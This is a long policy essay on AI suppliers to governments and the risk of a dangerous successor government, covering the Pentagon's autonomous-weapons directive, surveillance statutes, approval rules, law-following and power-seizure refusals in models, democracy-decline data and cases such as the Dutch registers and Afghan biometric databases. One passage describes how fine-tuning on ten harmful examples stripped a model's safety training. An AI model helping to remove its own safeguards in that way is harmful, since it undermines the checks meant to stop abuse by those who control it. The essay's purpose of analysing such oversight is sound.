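Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review certain weapons. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that it was still the core policy in June 2026.

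Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September. By early December the Pentagon had announced neither a new version nor a cancellation, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

A directive is the easiest limit in the table to remove, yet this one has lasted through three changes of president, most likely because it restricts the military so little. It never banned autonomous weapons, it doesn't clearly define "appropriate", and it allows waivers. It also leaves out much of what the military now does with AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI as such, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that regulators should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A limit's age is therefore poor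 evidence of its strength, unless the limit has stopped someone from doing what they wanted.

### The systems that carried on

The military's AI systems grew throughout this period. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Maven's contract four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and it opened GenAI.mil in December 2025. It used AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran, and Forethought cites reports that Claude was involved in both. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. The update to the directive on autonomous weapons was already late by then.

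A command like the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs authorisation from Congress. But the officials setting it up wrote in a memo of 30 November that, if Congress did not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They aim to have the command operating by October 2027.

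All this happened under one administration, which wanted more AI and fewer restrictions, so these events cannot show how a typical successor behaves. Biden's administration also inherited Maven, and it added limits, including the ones Trump later removed. Maven grew under both administrations, while each changed the limits to suit its own preferences.

### Statutes that have lasted

Legal limits on government can last. Congress has never repealed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 or the Privacy Act of 1974. The first has outlasted eight changes of president and the second nine, far more than any executive order on AI.

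After September 2001, the Bush administration secretly bypassed the surveillance act's special court with a programme called Stellarwind. In 2008 Congress wrote parts of the programme into law and shielded the telephone companies that had helped from lawsuits. That precedent might reassure present-day suppliers about their own legal risk.

The act still constrained the government while the government was breaking it. Bush had to keep the programme secret, and in 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme's legality until he changed part of it. They would have had a much weaker case if the only rule had been an order that the president could rewrite. A statute can strengthen limits further down the table, because staff can cite it when they refuse.

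More recent figures are also mildly encouraging. The FBI searched Section 702 material for Americans' information more than 57,000 times in 2023 and 5,518 times in 2024, the year Congress tightened the rules. The number rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, still about 87% below the 2023 level. The FBI had begun to tighten its own procedures before Congress acted, so the new rules do not explain the whole drop.

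The Privacy Act has weakened mostly through its exceptions. It bars agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent, but an agency can share them for a "routine use" that it defines itself, if it publishes a notice and allows 30 days for comment. Law enforcement has broad exemptions. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit under the act continued.

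AI may weaken both laws further even if no one amends them. Most of the Privacy Act's protections apply to files from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or number. An analyst who asks a model to find everyone in a set of records who seems hostile to the government has not searched by name or number, so some of those protections might not apply. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models are also weakening the rules that protect Americans in foreign-intelligence work. Rules about when an analyst may search for an American were written for people typing search terms, and they are hard to apply to a model that can read and summarise a whole collection.

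### Putting limits into statute

If statutes last longest, one remedy is to turn weaker limits into statutes. Forethought notes that the directive on autonomous weapons could be withdrawn at any time, and that members of Congress can attach new rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried this with a draft defence bill that would write the directive's human-judgment rule and review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to stop a weapon and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, which would restore one of the prohibitions from Biden's framework as a statute.

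A hostile successor could repeal such a law only with Congress's help, though the annual defence bill can remove limits as easily as add them. It could also underfund the law's enforcement. The committee gave the job of checking these weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office just after the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft is weaker on domestic surveillance than several rival bills, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

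Forethought goes further, proposing that agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. It also proposes giving national security whistleblowers more freedom to speak to Congress, and giving the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine secret uses of AI. Forethought thinks AI could be easier to audit than people, because models leave written records of their reasoning that other models can check. It does not expect developers to do the auditing, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

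A successor could keep perfect logs and dismiss everyone whose job was to read them, so where the readers work matters a great deal. After the Slaughter ruling, Congress can do little to stop the president from dismissing a watchdog inside the executive branch who exercises executive power. But the president cannot dismiss judges, congressional committees or the head of Congress's auditing office. Logs that go to them automatically would be much harder to suppress than logs that stay in the Pentagon. The logs also carry some risk, because a hostile government could search them for officials who had questioned its orders.

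### Approval by several parties

Forethought also suggests requiring more than one person's approval for dangerous systems, capping how much autonomous force anyone can command, and geofencing weapons with software that stops them from working in certain places.

Suppose a system needs k approvals from a group of n people, and the president can appoint or dismiss p of them. The requirement restrains the president only if

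p < k

Requiring three of five generals to agree does not stop a patient president who can remove any of them, because that president controls all five seats. If the president controlled only two seats, and Congress and the courts controlled the other three, at least one person outside the president's control would have to agree.

Such a panel would probably be unconstitutional in the United States if it approved military strikes, because that is plainly an executive power. It is more promising for surveillance, where judges already approve individual orders under the 1978 act. Approval rules could also slow a rogue commander, who cannot replace the other keyholders. Geofencing has a weakness similar to that of the panel of generals, because whoever controls the weapon's software can redraw the boundaries.

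### AI trained to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2025) proposes that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them. It calls an agent that is loyal to its user but indifferent to the law an "AI henchman". Forethought supports the idea for government systems and lists open questions, including which laws the agent should follow and how it should judge whether an action breaks one.

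The dismissals of 2025 show how much depends on the second question. An agent asked to process the removal of the inspectors general should have refused until Congress had received its notice, which would have delayed their removal by 30 days. The Slaughter case is harder. A Supreme Court precedent protected her in March 2025, so an agent that followed existing precedent would have refused to process her dismissal, which the Court found lawful 15 months later. An agent that deferred to the president's lawyers would have processed it, but would presumably have helped carry out Stellarwind too.

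A hostile successor could more simply change the law. Democratic backsliding often proceeds through legislation, and a law-following agent would carry out the new laws as faithfully as the old ones. Forethought mentions a narrower requirement that would avoid this problem, that government AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order, but concedes that this is difficult to assess. Both requirements also depend on a statute or policy requiring agencies to buy such models, which a successor could repeal or ignore.

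### Models that refuse to help seize power

Developers can train in a refusal of this kind without a statute. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asked the model to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even at Anthropic's own request. The company reasoned that such seizures have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI should not remove that check. But it wrote the document for its general-access models and said that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a version made for a classified network might behave differently. Forethought wants developers to write and test constitutions specifically for government use, but expects difficulty in deciding what a model should refuse, because one that refuses too much is useless to an army.

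Retraining can remove a model's refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stripped most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may resist better, but a government that holds the weights can keep trying, and one that cannot retrain a model can look for another model. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, agencies may customise models or develop their own, and they must bring in models from several vendors. They must also make sure that no company can materially modify a system without government approval, so a developer could not quietly add a refusal after delivery.

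Trained refusals are probably most useful against a sudden coup. Unless the plotters have prepared a compliant model in advance, they will need one immediately and cannot wait through months of security testing. An elected president has four years, so he or she could order a compliant replacement on the first day and wait for the testing to finish.

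## How likely a dangerous successor is, and whether suppliers ask

How much this matters depends on how often democracies end up with leaders who would give such an order. Two events are worth counting, and political scientists disagree about the danger partly because they count different ones. A *decline* is a substantial weakening of democracy, through gradual backsliding or something quicker, after which the country may still be a democracy. In a *breakdown*, the country stops being a democracy.

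### Decline in the V-Dem data

The largest source of data is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries on matters such as whether the legislature investigates the executive. V-Dem combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, the freedoms that make elections meaningful, and checks on the executive.

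V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies have no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies have elections, but they are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. Electoral democracies have free and fair elections. Liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that constrain the executive, and they protect civil liberties.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The report lists 44 countries as in decline, meaning that their scores on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy have dropped by more than 0.1 in total over a series of yearly falls. Of these countries, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those democracies have since broken down.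 The other 13, which include Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, make up about 15% of the world's democracies.

Fifteen of the 28 democracies on the list, or 54%, have broken down, which gives a rough estimate of the chance that a new decline will end in breakdown. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years, and some of them may still fail. The list also leaves out countries whose decline has ended, such as South Korea, where the president tried and failed to impose martial law in 2024. The record from 1900 to 2019 is worse, since democracies avoided a breakdown in only 19 of 96 such declines.

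The United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of that fall came in 2025, and it was the largest in a single year since the American data begin in 1789. Nord and colleagues reclassified the country as an electoral democracy after more than 50 years as a liberal democracy, though they note that it could still belong in the higher category. A fall of this size took more than four years in Viktor Orbán's Hungary and about a decade in Narendra Modi's India. The score for Congress's constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while the electoral scores hardly moved. V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relies on the 2024 election. The next report will cover the November 2026 midterms, which could move the score in either direction.

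A supplier that checked V-Dem's ratings before signing the main Maven contract in 2024 would have found the United States rated a liberal democracy, but that rating was out of date by the contract's second year.

### Wealth, age and breakdown

Rich democracies have rarely broken down. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski et al., 1996) covers 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, or 4,318 country-years, and records 40 transitions to dictatorship. It counts a country as a democracy if the opposition had some chance of winning an election and taking office, and it classes doubtful cases as dictatorships. By this definition, a government could spy on its opponents for years and still count as democratic, as long as it could lose an election.

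Przeworski and Fernando Limongi gave the best-known figures a year later. As Bernhard, Nordstrom and Reenock report in *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival* (2001), a democracy with an annual income below $1,000 per person had an expected lifetime of eight years, and one with an income between $1,001 and $2,000 had an expected lifetime of 18. If the risk of failure is the same every year, it equals one divided by the expected lifetime, which gives yearly risks of 12.5% and about 5.6%. No democracy had ever failed with an income above $6,055 per person, the level Argentina had reached before its 1976 coup.

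Some richer democracies have failed since then. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, identifies the richest as Hungary in 2018, with an income of about $26,000 per person, well above the old threshold even after adjusting for inflation. Excluding foreign occupations, he finds no breakdown above that income and none in a democracy more than 52 years old. The United States had an income of $55,000 per person in 2018, and one of his sources counts it as a democracy for 218 years.

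*How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) concludes that the probability of an American breakdown is extremely low. For the paper's 2021 draft, Treisman estimated the risk by fitting statistical models of democratic survival to historical data, including income, growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and neighbouring countries. The estimated yearly risk of breakdown in the United States was 0.04% on the Polity scale, which rates political competition and constraints on the executive, and 0.07% on V-Dem's classification. The estimated yearly risk of losing the status of "free" in the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation, was 0.6%. On the Polity figures, democracy was 115 times more likely to fail in Germany in 1932 than in the United States in 2018. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% for the country to face the risk that Chile faced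 in 1972, the year before its coup.

Democracies in general face a much higher risk. Treisman counts 22 democratic breakdowns from 2000 to 2018 using Polity data, 22 using Freedom House and 40 using V-Dem. The world had roughly 90 democracies in those years, so the yearly rate was between about 1.3% and 2.3%. Models fitted to data from before 2000, using only income and the strength of the state, predicted 22, 24 and 19 breakdowns respectively. The V-Dem prediction was less than half the actual number, and adding measures of how fragile each democracy was raised it to 46.

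According to the draft, 76% of the countries that have lost Freedom House's "free" status since 1972 lost it because elected leaders undermined democracy from within, and 23% because of coups. The dangerous successor is therefore most likely to be a government that came to power by election, and it may be the one that signed the contract.

Treisman's estimates for the United States are hard to test because no democracy as rich and as old has ever failed. Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, calls the United States by far the wealthiest country to face a serious threat of breakdown. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a personal blog post, found that every democracy that reached the age of 50 was still a democracy ten years later, but that there were so few cases that the true risk over those ten years could be as high as 14%. *Democracy's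 Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories would have pointed to the danger in the United States.

Treisman was estimating the risk of breakdown, so the fall in the American score in 2025 does not refute him. He thought erosion in the quality of American democracy was "still quite plausible", according to *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of one of his talks from Stanford's Europe Center. Erosion may matter more to a supplier than breakdown. Stellarwind and the dismissal of the inspectors general both happened while V-Dem counted the United States as a democracy, so the 0.04% estimate leaves out much of what a supplier should worry about.

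### Whether experts exaggerate the decline

In January 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether the world had become less democratic. They suggested that experts who constantly read about a crisis of democracy might start to rate the same conduct more harshly. They looked instead at indicators that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of global decline over the previous decade. They accepted that leaders might be doing damage in subtler ways that only experts would notice, but thought the existing evidence did not show that this was happening.

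Treisman supported them in a published comment, adding that global democracy was still near its all-time high even by the expert ratings. Freedom House's count of free countries fell from 90 to 84 between 2013 and 2023, a decline that Kaufman (2025) calls relatively modest.

A group of V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that election results don't reflect much of what has changed. A government that takes over the main broadcasters and harasses its critics may win by no more than it used to, and a count of defeated incumbents would not show the difference. The researchers also found little evidence that experts had become harsher over time.

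V-Dem's scores for Poland and Brazil have risen since 2022, which would be unlikely if experts everywhere had become more pessimistic. Experts' dislike of particular leaders could still explain this pattern, and may have affected the American score. But a developer assessing a single client does not have to rely on an index. It can check facts that do not depend on expert opinion, such as whether a president has dismissed the inspectors general.

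### How often democracies recover

Many democratic breakdowns do not last. The V-Dem Institute found that 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown and then a reversal, usually within about five years of the decline's start. In the last 30 years, democracy returned after 54% of breakdowns. Nord (2025) found a similar rate, 102 reversals in 198 episodes, for declines of every kind, including those in countries that were already autocracies.

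Nearly 90% of the countries that have gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 failed to hold their restored level of democracy for five years. Nord and colleagues report that Zambia restored electoral democracy by 2022 but was an electoral autocracy again in 2025, and that Poland's new government has struggled to undo some of what its predecessor left behind.

A good chance of recovery makes permanent tyranny less likely, but it does less to reduce the risk of abuse. In five years, the length of the main Maven contract, a government could search a great many records.

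### How a yearly risk adds up

A risk that looks small in any one year can become large over the life of a system. If the chance of a dangerous change is p each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such change in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of getting through all n years.

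| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 26% | 46% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |

These rates are only illustrative. The first two are close to the range of breakdown rates for all democracies since 2000, and the third would suit a poor democracy or a broader definition of the event. The event here is a serious decline or breakdown of democracy, under new or existing leaders. An ordinary change of government does not count, however much the new leaders differ from the old ones.

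The estimated risk for the United States depends heavily on the measure. Over 20 years, Treisman's lower yearly estimate of 0.04% adds up to 0.8%, and his higher one of 0.6% adds up to 11%. A developer might reasonably ignore a 0.8% risk, but probably not an 11% one, especially if it could not recover what it had sold.

A country that declined last year is more likely to decline this year, so yearly risks are not independent. A country that has been a democracy for decades is also safer than a new one. Applying an average rate to clients with different risks overstates how many will have a dangerous change. Suppose that half of a developer's clients face no risk and the other half face 6% a year, for an average of 3%. After 20 years, about 71% of the risky half will have had a dangerous change, which is about 36% of all clients rather than the 46% in the table. The developer would do better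 to estimate each client's risk separately.

A supplier with several client governments faces more risk than a supplier with only one of them. If ten democracies each have a 1% yearly chance of giving way to a dangerous successor, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 63%. Neighbours and allies often decline at the same time, which would make this figure somewhat lower but the worst outcomes worse, because more of them would fail together.

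### What AI developers ask

Anthropic's usage policy restricts what customers may do with Claude, but the company can make exceptions for governments. *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) announced contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". A help page listed factors the company considered in choosing agencies, including their legal authorities, their safeguards against misuse, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight.

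Anthropic's *Usage Policy* itself has a more general clause, which allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out*, a page from a site that tracks companies' terms, objects that Anthropic alone decides what is adequate.

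Anthropic's published criteria describe the agency as it is when the company decides. Asking about oversight is sensible, because strong oversight may outlast the leaders who accepted it and so might affect how a later government behaves. But anyone who assessed American oversight in the summer of 2024 would have counted inspectors general and privacy-board members whom Trump dismissed the following January. A later government can also widen the agency's legal authorities and then ask for a wider contract. The criteria don't require Anthropic to estimate the chance of such changes or to repeat the assessment after an election, although Amodei does worry about later governments when considering where to build data centres abroad.

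OpenAI's criteria are looser. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and offers their citizens customised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI said the programme was for countries that wanted to build on "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. It said it would coordinate with the US government. In the announcement, OpenAI set no minimum standard for a partner's elections or courts and did not mention what would happen if a partner's government changed character.

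The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy. OpenAI defends such deals by arguing that these countries will otherwise build on AI from authoritarian rivals. That may be right, but the argument is about competition with China and would apply to almost any client. OpenAI's principle also concerns how a partner uses AI, so the company would need to monitor that use for as long as the system ran. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, has at least said that it scores countries on factors such as the rule of law before selling to them.

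### What arms-export rules ask

Governments have been supplying dangerous things to other governments for longer than AI developers have. The European Union's common rules on arms exports, adopted in 2008, give member states eight criteria for deciding whether to grant a licence. A state must refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression. It must also refuse exports that would provoke or prolong armed conflict, or aggravate existing tensions, in the destination country. Another criterion covers the risk that someone will divert the equipment within that country or re-export it.

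A "clear risk" concerns the future, so an official could refuse a licence because a coup looked likely. But the rules focus mainly on existing tensions and the buyer's current attitude to human rights. A stable democracy with a good record would pass easily, even if the equipment would last 30 years. No criterion requires an official to consider who might govern the country late in that period.

American law has a similar emphasis. The Foreign Assistance Act generally bars security assistance to a government that engages in a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. President Obama's 2014 arms-transfer policy went further by directing officials to consider the risk that a significant change in the recipient's political or security situation could lead to inappropriate use or transfer of the weapons. Of the criteria described here, this one comes closest to judging a client by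 who might succeed it.

Obama's policy, which included a rule about allowing for changes of government, was a presidential directive. Trump replaced it in 2018 with a policy that gave more weight to American industry. Biden replaced Trump's policy in 2023, and in 2025 Trump told officials to apply the 2018 version again.

Arms-export rules also don't cover domestic sales. When an American developer supplies the Pentagon, it needs no export licence, and no official has to consider how the United States might be governed in ten years. A government is not well placed to make that judgement about itself, so if anyone makes it before the sale, it will probably have to be the developer.

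The developer could get a rough answer with little effort. Treisman tested his models by estimating them on data up to 2017 and listing the 20 electoral democracies and the 20 liberal democracies at greatest risk. Over the next two years, seven electoral democracies became autocracies, and four of them were on his list. Four liberal democracies dropped to the electoral category, and all four were on his list of liberal democracies. But 32 of the 40 listed countries did not fall in those two years, and two of the four liberal democracies that fell, Chile and the Czech Republic, were back in V-Dem's top category by 2025. A developer that refused every country on such a list would therefore turn away many clients that stayed democratic. A high risk score would be a better reason to shorten a contract or sell a narrower system than to refuse the sale.

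## Systems that later governments inherited

A risk score estimates how likely a dangerous successor is, but not how that successor would use the systems it inherited. The best available evidence on that question is what earlier successors did. Undemocratic successors took the state and its records by force in the Netherlands in 1940 and in Afghanistan and Myanmar in 2021. The American cases, which concern immigration records and the software that searches them, are examples of function creep under lawfully elected governments. They provide little evidence about tyranny because courts and voters could still object, but they involve the kind of succession a developer is most likely to see.

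### The Dutch population registers

Dutch municipalities had kept registers of their residents for ordinary administration since 1850, under uniform national rules. From 1938 each resident had an individual card, and people had to report every change of address or marital status. Jacobus Lentz, who headed the national inspectorate that supervised the registers, proudly described the system to German statisticians. *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936) included a section on the services the register might provide in future.

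Germany invaded in May 1940, and the occupiers took over the registers and the officials who ran them. By July a senior German official wanted the names of all Jews in the country. The occupiers first planned to compile a central list from the municipal cards, which would have required no cooperation from the Jews. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how Lentz dissuaded them. The cards recorded only whether a person belonged to a Jewish congregation, whereas the Nazi definition depended on grandparents, and tracing those through the older registers would have taken years. Lentz also expected the security police to muddle such a list.

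In January 1941 the occupiers instead ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the local mayor. Very few people evaded the order, partly because many assumed that the authorities could easily find the same facts in existing records. The old registers may therefore have helped the persecution even where nobody consulted them. Lentz's office sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that submitted forms and tabulated the results on a rented punch-card machine. By October 1941 it had counted 140,001 people whom the occupiers classed as fully Jewish.

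Officials then used the municipal registers to keep this information current, which a single census could not have done. They marked the cards of Jewish residents with a J and a small clip, and in 1942 the municipalities had to send up-to-date addresses to the office that organised deportations. Most Jews received a summons at the address on their card, or the police came there to take them away. Bulmash, in *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities*, writes that the SS also used the identity cards Lentz had developed and his maps of where Jews lived.

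The Germans murdered about 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands, the highest share in north-western Europe, and many historians have partly blamed the quality of the registers. Tammes tested this explanation by comparing 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. He sorted them by whether Jews were registered before the deportations and killings, registered late or in only part of the territory, or never registered. The share of victims was on average about 11 percentage points higher with each step away from full registration, though a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.196). In Denmark, which had no register of Jews, more than 90% survived. In the three other places without one, the killers murdered over 90%, relying on local collaborators, and many of the victims lived close together in Jewish districts.

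This comparison refutes the claim that genocide requires a register, but it is much weaker evidence that the Dutch registers made no difference. The countries without registration were mostly in eastern Europe, where the occupiers shot people near their homes and more neighbours were willing to collaborate. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of registers with the effects of other differences between east and west.

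Tammes considers his comparison of Dutch municipalities the stronger test. Survival in the 122 municipalities with at least 25 Jewish residents ranged from under 15% to over 75%, although all of them had registered their Jewish residents in the same way. Zeeland, where officials began making lists first, had the highest survival rate of any province. Because registration was the same everywhere, it cannot explain these local differences, but it may still have raised the death rate everywhere. The municipal figures show that other factors mattered a great deal, such as a police chief in Amsterdam who willingly sent his men to collect thousands of people at night. Tammes accepts that the high Dutch toll seems partly due to registration.

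The Italians destroyed their lists of Jewish names when they withdrew from Athens in 1943, and the city's rabbi and community leaders refused to supply new ones. The Germans ordered Jews to register at the synagogue instead, and deportations followed in March 1944. The loss of the records delayed the occupiers by some months, which could have been enough for some families to hide.

### Afghanistan's biometric and payroll databases

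Foreign governments and the Afghan state spent nearly two decades collecting data on Afghans. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, examined six systems. The American military had been storing fingerprints, iris scans and photographs since 2004 to identify people who might be a threat and people who worked for it. Its database held records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. The Afghan government ran a similar database to keep Taliban infiltrators out of the army and police. It also issued electronic identity cards, called e-Tazkiras, and had separate payroll systems for its security forces, its intelligence agency and its judges.

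APPS, the payroll system for Afghan soldiers and police, held especially revealing personal data. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases* reports that it contained about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields, including the recruit's relatives, home village and the people who had vouched for them. The Pentagon paid for APPS, which had been in use for only six months when the Afghan government collapsed and the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021.

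Some Afghans had expected this. Five of the judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had hidden their profession when they applied for an identity card, and a deputy commander in the armed forces had registered as a farmer. They had reason to worry, because journalists had reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were scanning bus passengers' fingerprints and executing those they identified as members of the security forces.

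The Taliban tried to use the systems they inherited. In November 2021 they held a former military commander for 12 days and scanned his irises and fingerprints with an American handheld device. He said they told him they would kill him if he turned out to be a soldier, but they found no match and released him. Such devices could store several thousand profiles without a connection to any central database. A judge who had fled her home learned that Taliban members had gone on to her mother's house. She believed that only the judges' payroll system contained that address. The Taliban also tried to make a company keep maintaining one of the systems by detaining two of its senior employees, but the company refused.

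Nobody outside the Taliban seems to know how many of the databases they can read. A former official told a journalist that the Taliban had APPS. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to it a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. Nationality For All, a rights group, thought the American military's database had probably been breached but said it had no concrete evidence.

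Later evidence points to discrimination more than extermination. *Treatment of certain profiles and groups of the population*, a January 2026 report from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites sources who say the Taliban use biometrics to identify and dismiss former government personnel in their own security forces. Some former soldiers could not register a car because the required biometric check reveals their service. The Taliban have killed and tortured former officials despite an amnesty, but there have been no large-scale purges. Investigative journalists reported in 2025 that Taliban officials had tortured three former elite soldiers to get their colleagues' contact details. The officials would have had less need to do this if they had a working database of those colleagues, though the contact details in an old payroll record might have been out of date.

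The victims' profiles also reveal little about the databases' role. EUAA's *Motives and victim profiles* cites several sources who found no pattern in which former officials were harmed, and personal feuds and tribal conflicts were often involved. The United Nations mission recorded 800 violations against former officials up to June 2023, and judges and prosecutors made up only 2% of the victims despite their detailed payroll system. That share may be small because there were few judges, many of whom had fled or gone into hiding. There is good reason to believe that inherited data harmed particular people in Afghanistan, but there is no good estimate of how many would have been safe without it.

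### Myanmar's cameras

Myanmar's elected government began planning its Safe City project in 2018 to fight crime. On 14 December 2020 it switched on 335 cameras in eight townships of the capital, Naypyidaw. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar facial recognition system threatens rights* (2021) reports that the cameras scanned faces and number plates and alerted the authorities when they detected someone on a wanted list. The Chinese company Huawei supplied most of the equipment but said that other suppliers had provided the recognition software. The project cost about $1.2 million.

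The army seized power on 1 February 2021, seven weeks after the cameras started working. Myanmar had no law on the collection or storage of personal data, so the new junta had few protections to remove. On 13 February it suspended three sections of a 2017 privacy law, which among other things had required a court order for surveillance and for detention beyond 24 hours.

The junta then expanded the system. Reuters' *Myanmar's junta rolls out Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities* (2022) described tenders for facial-recognition cameras in several more cities, and DW reported that the plans covered all 14 states and divisions. Fulcrum's *Myanmar's digital authoritarianism* says that the authorities have arrested protesters after matching their faces. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, says the authorities match camera images against the national registration card databases.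 If so, combining the cameras with an ordinary civil register gave the junta more than the cameras alone would have.

The inheritance itself may not have mattered much. The junta could have bought 335 cameras itself, and it soon bought many more from the same Chinese manufacturers. It did get a working control room, local installers and a supplier relationship in its first weeks, when the protests were largest, but Naypyidaw was not the centre of those protests. Yangon, the largest city, already had about 3,000 older cameras. The generals had also never fully given up control of policing, since the constitution let the army choose the minister in charge of the police even under the elected government, so a supplier would have needed to check who controlled the cameras even before the change of government.

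### American records given in confidence

In 2012 the Obama administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which gives some people who came to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. Applicants had to give the government their names, addresses, fingerprints and evidence that they were in the country without legal status. The Department of Homeland Security said it would not pass this information to its enforcement agencies for deportation, except in circumstances such as crime or fraud, but it reserved the right to change this policy at any time. Nearly 800,000 people had received protection by 2017.

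President Trump inherited their files in January 2017 and ordered an end to the programme that September. The Supreme Court blocked the order in 2020 because the administration had not justified it properly. In 2018 a federal judge in Maryland enforced the promise about the files by barring the department from using them for enforcement, but an appeals court overturned that part of the ruling the following year. ProPublica reported in 2020, from internal e-mails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, had access to DACA recipients' information despite the promise. In 2022 the Biden administration put the restriction into a formal regulation, which is harder to withdraw than a statement on a website.

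ICE has arrested some DACA recipients since Trump returned to office in 2025. These arrests do not show that the agency used DACA applications to find people, because it has many other ways to get an address. DACA is therefore not a proven case of harm, but it does show a weak limit on how a government can use applicants' information. For the programme's first ten years, applicants had to trust the sitting president to keep that limit.

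Tax records had much stronger protection. Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long assured them that their returns were confidential. Congress wrote that confidentiality into law in 1976, after President Nixon tried to use tax files against his opponents. One of the law's exceptions lets the IRS give some information to agencies investigating non-tax crimes.

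In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security departments agreed to use that exception for immigration enforcement. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000 of them, under 4%.

Judges disagreed over whether this was legal. In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement because she read it as covering only genuine criminal investigations. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing. She concluded in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times by releasing addresses when ICE had not supplied the identifying details the statute required. That month the D.C. Circuit agreed with Friedrich that the agreement itself was probably lawful, while a judge in Boston barred ICE from using the data it had received.

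The statute did better than the DACA promise because it gave taxpayers a legal claim and gave the judges a definite standard for judging the agencies' conduct. But it did not prevent the transfer, and ICE had held the addresses for more than three months when Kollar-Kotelly ruled. There is solid evidence that the government used the records for a purpose that the people in them had been told to rule out. It is much less clear how many arrests resulted, especially because ICE can also buy addresses from commercial data brokers.

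### Palantir's software at ICE

The Obama administration also bought the software that ICE now uses to organise deportations. In 2014 ICE gave Palantir a contract worth up to $41 million for Investigative Case Management, a system that links records on people's travel, immigration history, relatives, vehicles and telephone numbers. Its main user was the branch of ICE that investigates smuggling, trafficking and other crimes.

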